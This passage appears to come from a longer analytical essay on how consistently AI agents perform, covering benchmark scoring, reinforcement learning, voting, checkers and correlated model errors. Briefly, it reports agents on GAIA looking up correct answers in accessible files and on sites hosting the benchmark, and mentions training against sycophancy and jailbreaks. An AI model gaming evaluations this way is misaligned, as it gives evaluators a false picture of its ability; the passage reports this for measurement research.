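By this measure, the newer models have improved a little on τ-bench. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors, but no more reliable.

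However, the way the score is calculated leaves it little room to rise. Consistency makes up a third of the score and is itself an average of three parts (same results, same actions and same resources), so getting the same result each time makes up only a ninth. An agent that went from the lowest score among the 15 agents on that part (0.55) to the highest (0.87) would gain less than 0.04 overall. Robustness makes up another third, and 12 of the 15 agents already score at least 0.92 on it.

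Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, overall reliability has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, but it is only about 0.026 higher for each extra 10 percentage points of accuracy. Whether that counts as lagging depends on how we compare the two scales. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% among these agents, while reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of the score also rises automatically with accuracy. The study measures predictability with a Brier score, computed as one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure on every task. Its Brier score is 0.35 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, though in both cases its confidence gives no information about which tasks it will complete. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, the one with discrimination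 near chance, scores 0.81.

The robustness scores have a different weakness, because they compare average success rates. If rewording the tasks makes an agent fail ten it used to solve, but also solve ten others that it previously failed, its success rate stays the same and it gets a perfect robustness score.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is subjective, and recommend looking at the individual scores. They leave safety out of the total because averaging would hide rare disasters. They chose their measures before running the experiments, so they could not pick ones that favoured their hypothesis. In their post about the study, they point out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their February results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this forecast,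 because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The February results also had errors that the team has since fixed. The formula for consistency was faulty, and the GAIA software let agents reach the answers. A file in a folder they could open contained the correct answer, the paths of attached files revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Agents also failed every task that involved a particular type of spreadsheet because the software lacked a program they needed. Both software faults could distort consistency as well as accuracy, because agents that look up answers can seem accurate and consistent, while agents without the program fail every time.

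### Why better models can look less consistent

A model's success rate limits how much its results can vary. The table shows what happens if a model has the same probability of success on every task and attempts are independent.

| Success rate | Chance that two attempts disagree | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | practically 0 |
| 30% | 42% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 32% | 17% |
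| 90% | 18% | 43% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 2% | 92% |

Increasing a model's success rate from 80% to 99% raises its chance of eight successes in a row from 17% to 92%. An employer who needs every attempt to succeed may therefore find that models go from useless to dependable in a year, after what looks like a modest gain on an ordinary benchmark.

When a model's success rate is low, improvement makes it less consistent. A model that improves from 10% to 50% is more useful, but its attempts disagree almost three times as often because it no longer fails nearly every time.

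The Princeton dashboard shows this pattern. With five attempts per task, a consistency score of C means two attempts at the same task disagree a fraction 0.625 × (1 − C) of the time.

| Agents | Success rate | Chance that two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The four most accurate | 75–80% | 8–12% |
| The ten in the middle | 28–71% | 17–28% |
| The least accurate | 17% | 12.5% |

The least accurate agent is more consistent than all ten agents of middling accuracy, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time. The four most accurate agents give different results across repeated runs about half as often as a typical agent in the middle group. The overall score understates this improvement, although Rabanser and colleagues caution that current frontier models do not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The τ-bench score is also based on only 26 airline tasks, so each task counts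 for nearly 4% of it.

In Rabanser and colleagues' study, calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size, but smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, and so vary more from run to run. But smaller models also tend to be less accurate, and some of their consistency may come from failing every time. Rabanser and colleagues similarly explain that some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones because they so rarely answer the hardest ones correctly. A fair test of size would compare small and large models with the same success rate.

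Models with equal accuracy can still differ in consistency, so it is worth measuring when choosing between them. Two agents on the dashboard have success rates of 79.0% and 79.1%, but repeated attempts had different outcomes on about 8% of tasks for one and 12% for the other. For another two agents, which succeed about half the time, the figures are 21% and 28%.

### A choice that models can calculate

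Mikaelson and colleagues avoided the link with accuracy by using a question with no right answer. In the test described earlier, models chose between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and various guaranteed payments, which showed how much they valued the gamble. The researchers looked for a trend across fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with up to three sizes per generation. They used a temperature of 1 and left extended reasoning off.

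The standard deviation of a model's valuation fell from one generation to the next at every size, with one exception, the step from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6 mini. In every generation, the larger models were steadier than the smaller ones. Changes to the answer format and the order of the options also had less effect on newer and larger models, though GPT-5.4's two smaller versions broke the trend. (The paper labels the standard deviation "stability", so its statement that stability decreases means that models became steadier.)

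The models' preferences changed at the same time. The full-size GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average and the sure payments were whole numbers, so a model that always follows the average switches from the gamble to the sure payment between 9 and 10, a valuation of about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff and compare it with the sure payment, which gives the same answer each time. Older models came closer to 9.5 when they could reason before answering or saw all the payments at once, which supports this explanation because both make the calculation easier.

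Models can also be steady without calculating averages. The team gave them realistic scenarios in which they tended to avoid risk. In some, a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Here the models made the cautious choice however the researchers varied the prompt, and their valuations shifted by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale. In others, a bad outcome just meant less of something, such as revenue, and the prompt didn't settle whether to maximise it or play safe. Valuations then shifted by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is steady when the situation leaves it one obvious rule to follow, and unsteady when it has to choose a rule each time.

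This would also explain why consistency on a simple choice doesn't carry over to long tasks. An agent repairing a program has to decide where to look, what to change and when to stop, often without a rule to settle any of these. If small differences between runs change one of those decisions, the later steps start from a different point.

The trend comes from one company's models and one basic question, and even similar questions can give different results. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral on the token gamble. It was also neutral on dollar gambles with an average payoff of $10, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a sure payment about 8% lower. Not every new model fits the trend, either. Claude Opus 5 was the least steady of the four frontier models in the study.

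### Tasks that take hours

In *Autolab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 engineering and research tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours. In each task, the agent must improve something that works but could be much better, such as a slow sorting program. Scores run from 0, for no useful improvement, to 1. Each model attempted every task three times. The table shows eight of the 11 main models, with the spread between attempts averaged over tasks.

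| Model | Average score | Standard deviation | Best attempt minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.099 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 0.114 | 0.21 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.54 | 0.152 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.52 | 0.189 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.45 | 0.189 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.43 | 0.127 | 0.23 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.35 | 0.152 | 0.28 |

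Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and varied least between attempts. Across all 11 models, the correlation between average score and standard deviation is −0.59, but without Opus 4.6 it shrinks to −0.22, so the two were only weakly related among the other models. The estimates of spread are rough because they rest on three attempts per task. The averages in this table are higher than those in the paper's main results (0.68 for Opus 4.6), so the two sets are not directly comparable. By the paper's own figures, Opus 4.6's spread is between 52% and 87% of that of the other top models, not less than half as the text states.

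Xu and colleagues also divide each model's standard deviation by its average score, which makes weak models look less steady. MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 have the same standard deviation, but the ratio is 0.28 for MiMo and 0.44 for MiniMax, because MiniMax has a lower average score. The ratio is useful for judging how far a score might fall relative to its usual level, but it depends on ability as well as steadiness.

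The differences can be large on individual tasks. When asked to build the smallest possible network that could play a game, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on one attempt and zero on the other two. Opus 4.6 was the steadiest model in the study, but it scored zero on all three attempts to speed up a Fourier transform, a common signal-processing calculation. The other ten models averaged between 0.35 and 0.57 on that task.

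Long tasks also give agents more ways to fail that have little to do with skill. Xu and colleagues read the 302 attempts that scored zero and found that some agents had stopped after hardly trying, while others had worked until time ran out without submitting anything. An agent that misjudges the time on one attempt out of three can score well on the other two and still get zero on that one.

Results on a long task can change quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. In April 2026, one version of the model completed the attack in three out of ten attempts, and in May, a later version did so in six out of ten. The increase could be due to chance, because with only ten attempts each, two versions of equal ability would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

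If the improvement is real, a small gain on each step would be enough to produce it. Suppose all 32 steps must succeed, and each has the same, independent chance of success. A 30% success rate then requires 96.3% per step and a 60% rate requires 98.4%, so the later version would make fewer than half as many errors per step. But because its success rate is closer to a half, two of its attempts would have different outcomes 48% of the time instead of 42%, and someone who measured only consistency would conclude that the model had got worse.

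Most of the disagreement between the Princeton study and the Rethink Priorities study (Mikaelson et al.) therefore comes from what they measured. Newer models vary less on short questions that a calculation can settle. On long tasks with many possible routes, the outcome can remain uncertain even when the error rate at each step is much lower. Results also vary most at middling success rates, and models keep returning to those rates as developers write harder benchmarks.

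### What reinforcement learning changes

Much of the recent improvement in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. In a common version, a model attempts the same problem several times and the software marks each answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

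This method trains the model by comparing its successful and failed attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns little or nothing from that problem. With eight attempts, a model that solves a problem half the time will almost always produce both right and wrong answers, while one that solves it 1% of the time will produce both in only about 8% of cases. The training therefore mostly turns problems the model sometimes solves into ones it usually solves.

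An invented example shows how this affects different measures. A model attempts 100 problems. Before training, its success rate is 50% on each of 60 problems, 2% on each of another 20, and zero on the last 20. Training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 57% |
| pass^8 | 0.2% | 40% |
| pass@256 | 80% | 60% |

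The trained model succeeds nearly twice as often on a single attempt and is far more reliable over eight attempts, but it can solve fewer problems than the original model when both get hundreds of attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the originals caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem (pass@128). They concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions already within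 their reach, and had not taught them new ways to reason.

In reply, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) question whether pass@k measures reasoning at all when k is large. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that base models often reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also right, the trained models did better than the base models. Luck could explain some of the right answers. AIME competition answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts.

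Longer training may also change the result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. This shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, at least for a small model on certain tasks, but it doesn't show that most such training does.

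Which side is right matters less for reliability. A company handling refunds needs a model that regularly succeeds at tasks it used to get right only occasionally. Losing rare solutions matters more to someone searching for a mathematical proof.

The benefit may not extend to work that software can't check. Rabanser and colleagues infer from the uneven progress in their scores that developers already train models for calibration and safety, but perhaps not yet for consistency or discrimination. They can't confirm this because developers keep training details secret.

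### Rewarding agreement

Developers can also train a model to answer more consistently when a question is repeated. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, and the training rewards the attempts that gave the most common answer. This roughly tripled the success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on AIME 2024 without giving it the correct answers.

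Like a majority vote, the method works only when the model's most common answer is usually right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the training pushes it towards being wrong on every attempt. The model becomes more consistent, but a user who asks the question twice will no longer see conflicting answers that could reveal the error.

Other training aims to stop a model's answer from changing when a prompt includes text that should not matter, such as a hint of what the user would like to hear. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models to answer prompts containing such text the same way they had answered the plain versions. This made the models less likely to flatter users or to follow prompts designed to get round their safety rules. The training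 does not improve the original answer, so a model that gets the plain prompt wrong learns to get its variants wrong too.

Training for consistency can also conflict with the exploration that reinforcement learning depends on, because a model that always tries the same approach never discovers a better one. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that agents could explore different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan once in use. This would work better for jobs like processing refunds, where the same few situations keep coming up, than for software repair, where the right plan depends on what the agent finds in the code.

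## How far retries, votes and checks make up for variance

Perhaps we should compare a person with a whole system, including repeated attempts and checks, rather than with a single attempt by a model. A company can run a model several times on the same task, test the results and deliver only the best one, so its customers never see the failures. An erratic model could then be part of a dependable system, provided the extra attempts and checks cost less than the failures they prevent.

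### Five votes or three tries

The simplest system takes a majority vote. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least three out of five succeed is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

Taking a majority vote over five independent attempts raises an 80% success rate to 94%, but lowers a 40% rate to 32%. With 25 votes, the figures are 99.96% and 15%. Voting helps on tasks the model usually gets right and hurts on the others, so the gains and losses can nearly cancel. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on half its tasks and 40% of the time on the other half, five votes raise its average from 60% to only 63%, while requiring five times as many attempts.

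The formula assumes that the right answer needs more than half the votes, but it can win with fewer if the wrong answers differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, yet the right answer wins the vote because the wrong ones are scattered. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Five attempts at writing a program will produce five different programs, so each gets only one vote.

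The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which had models reason through each question up to 40 times and took the most common final answer. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM-540B improved from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. This took roughly 40 times as much generated text as a single answer.

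A system with a perfect checker does much better. It can try until an attempt passes, so it fails only if every attempt fails, and its success rate over k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. For a model that succeeds 40% of the time, the chance is 78%, whereas voting would lower its success rate. Retrying also takes fewer attempts than voting, because the system stops at the first success. At an 80% success rate, it needs only 1.24 attempts on average.

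### What a checker lets through

Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right result but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the system retries until the checker accepts something. The share of accepted results that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If p is 80% and f is 10%, this is 97.6%. More retries can't raise it, because the system doesn't retry a wrong result once the checker has accepted it. The less often a model succeeds, the more the checker's mistakes matter. If a model succeeds on one attempt in 100 and the checker accepts one in every 100 wrong results, about half the accepted results are wrong.

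Formal proofs have a nearly perfect checker. Code with good tests comes close, but tests catch only the faults their writers thought of. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports finding incorrect solutions that had passed a benchmark's own tests. No software can reliably check a legal opinion, a market forecast or a medical diagnosis when the system produces it. A person has to review the result, as in the invoice example, or a second model can, though it may make the same mistake as the first.

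A system also can't retry an irreversible action, such as a payment or an email. Even repeating a payment that seems to have failed can do harm, because the first one may have gone through. Hägele and colleagues call combining several attempts impractical for agents acting in the world, since they usually can't return the world to its earlier state. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which uses one agent to check another's work on a computer, avoids the problem by giving the checking agent read-only access. The checking agent can inspect a file many times without changing anything, but if it created a file or bought an item, the system would have to restore the computer's earlier state before the next check.

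An agent can still compare options before it acts. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) has a coding agent propose several next actions at critical steps and a second model choose which one to carry out. A company could also have an agent try a change on a copy of its database first. Neither method helps much when the result depends on how a customer or another company responds.

### Choosing between finished attempts

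When a task has no perfect checker, a system may produce a good result and then fail to choose it. Sun and colleagues measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an 89-task version of the command-line benchmark, using five existing runs per task. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of run mattered only on the other 36.

| How the system chose a run | Tasks solved, out of 89 | Out of the 36 mixed tasks |
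|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna scored the records of the runs | 74 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the records of the runs | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna inspected and tested the results | 80 | 30 |
| A perfect checker | 86 | 36 |

Reading the record of a run was often not enough to judge it. On the mixed tasks, 139 of Luna's 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it hardly distinguished good runs from bad ones. Agents that could open files and run tests did better, though the count of 80 is generous. It includes tasks on which a passing run tied for first with a failing one, and a real system would have to choose between them.

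Other studies have found the same difficulty in choosing the right attempt. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Extra attempts raised pass@k, but neither voting nor a model judge could turn all of that gain into correct final answers. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gave agents one retry with feedback after a failure, and concluded that the remaining room for improvement was in choosing the right attempt rather than producing one.

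Extra attempts are expensive on long tasks because the system has to finish every run before it can choose one. Bjarnason and colleagues used 430,000 tokens per attempt for software repair. At that rate, five runs use about 1.7 million more tokens per task than one run, not counting any checking.

Running a task three times can raise an agent's score when a reliable scorer picks the best run. On the engineering tasks that Xu and colleagues gave to agents, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 per run and 0.76 with the best of three, while GPT-5.4 went from 0.36 to 0.53. Each run used roughly 5 to 7 million tokens, so the two extra runs added 10 to 14 million per task. GPT-5.4's best of three was still well below Opus 4.6's average, so a company might do better to pay for one run of a stronger model.

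### Mistakes in common

The arithmetic for votes and retries assumes that attempts fail independently, but copies of one model tend to fail together because the same tasks are hard for all of them. The steady agent that always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100 gains nothing from any number of votes. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers per question from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, on graduate-level science questions. The random part of the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but the systematic part did not change.

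Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, which had more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

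Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the test rather than from anything the models have in common. A badly worded question can have one tempting wrong option that people would choose too. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on an answer that the test marks as a mistake. Except when the key is wrong, the agreement has the same effect on a vote whatever its source.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

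Voting can still help a user who doesn't know which model is best. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every trio from 30 models on general knowledge and reasoning questions. The vote beat the best of the three models in only 10% of trios. This rose to 19% when the study picked the best model using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, which is closer to a user's position. By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of mixed groups of models differed enough for voting to work in practice, mainly on classification tasks.

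### A hundred copies and a hundred employees

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel's votes are equivalent to. The estimate uses the earlier formula for converting repeated attempts into independent ones, but replaces the ICC with the average correlation between voters' errors. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

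Kohli also estimated that ten people's votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions. Extending these results to panels of 100, and using the intraclass correlations of the agents described earlier for copies of one model, gives:

| Panel of 100 | Correlation between errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, on long tasks | 0.50–0.78 | 1.3–2.0 |
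| Different models, on sentence pairs | 0.33–0.39 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Different people, on sentence pairs | 0.08–0.16 | 6–11 |

A hundred people are worth far fewer than 100 independent votes, but several times as many as a hundred copies of one model. The figures probably make people look better than they are, because the "right" answer in Kohli's data was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so the majority of people could never be marked wrong, as a majority of models could. The copies also did different tasks from the other two groups.

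Votes that are more independent are not necessarily more accurate. Careless slips are independent, so errors in a group of careless people can have a low correlation. A hundred copies of the erratic agent would count as 100 independent votes.

Other evidence suggests that people's mistakes are more varied than models'. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 high-school students' exam solutions with 224 solutions that various models wrote to the same 14 problems. When software mapped the mistakes by meaning, the models' mistakes fell into tight groups, while the students' were spread out. However, every model had the same instruction to imitate a student, which may have made their mistakes more alike.

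In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, reported in earlier research. The comparison is weak unless both figures come from equally predictable questions, because when an event surprises everyone, all forecasters miss in the same direction, even if they worked independently.

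Shared mistakes matter most to an employer when nobody has noticed them. If one employee misreads a new tax rule, a colleague may catch the error or handle other clients correctly. If a model misreads it, a hundred copies will probably get every return the rule affects wrong. But once somebody finds the mistake, one change to the instructions may correct all the copies, while the company would have to retrain its employees one at a time.

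### Equal budgets, time and checks

People's work also goes through safeguards, such as second readers and second signatures. Comparing a model that votes and checks itself with a person working alone is the same kind of mistake as comparing a single model run with human work that others have checked.

Suppose a person succeeds on 90% of tasks and a model on 80% of attempts at each task, and that a reviewer finds and corrects two-thirds of anyone's failures:

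| Who does the work | Success before review | Success after review |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 90% | 96.7% |
| The model, one attempt | 80% | 93.3% |
| The model, five independent votes | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| The model, five votes that always agree | 80% | 93.3% |

The model with five independent votes beats the person when both have a reviewer and when neither does. It loses only when the person alone has a reviewer, 94.2% to 96.7%. If its five attempts always agree, it loses even when both have a reviewer. The reviewer may miss a larger share of one's mistakes than of the other's, so testers would have to measure both rates.

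A fair comparison would give the model and the person the same budget, the same deadline, and the same tests and other checks to use while they work. Neither should see the final scoring. The budget should cover failed attempts as well as the checks. An equal deadline favours the model, because a company can run five copies at once while a person has to make five attempts in turn. Testers should count this as a real advantage.

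Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and programs for graphics processors, with a checker that could score every attempt. Running more independent agents soon stopped helping. The best result from ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. At equal dollar cost, teams using a model with 27 billion parameters beat a frontier model on half the tasks.

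Researchers could run the same test on people by replacing the frontier model with a company's own engineers and giving them the same money, deadline and checker. They should also test a group of engineers who can spend part of the budget on the model, since an employer can use both.
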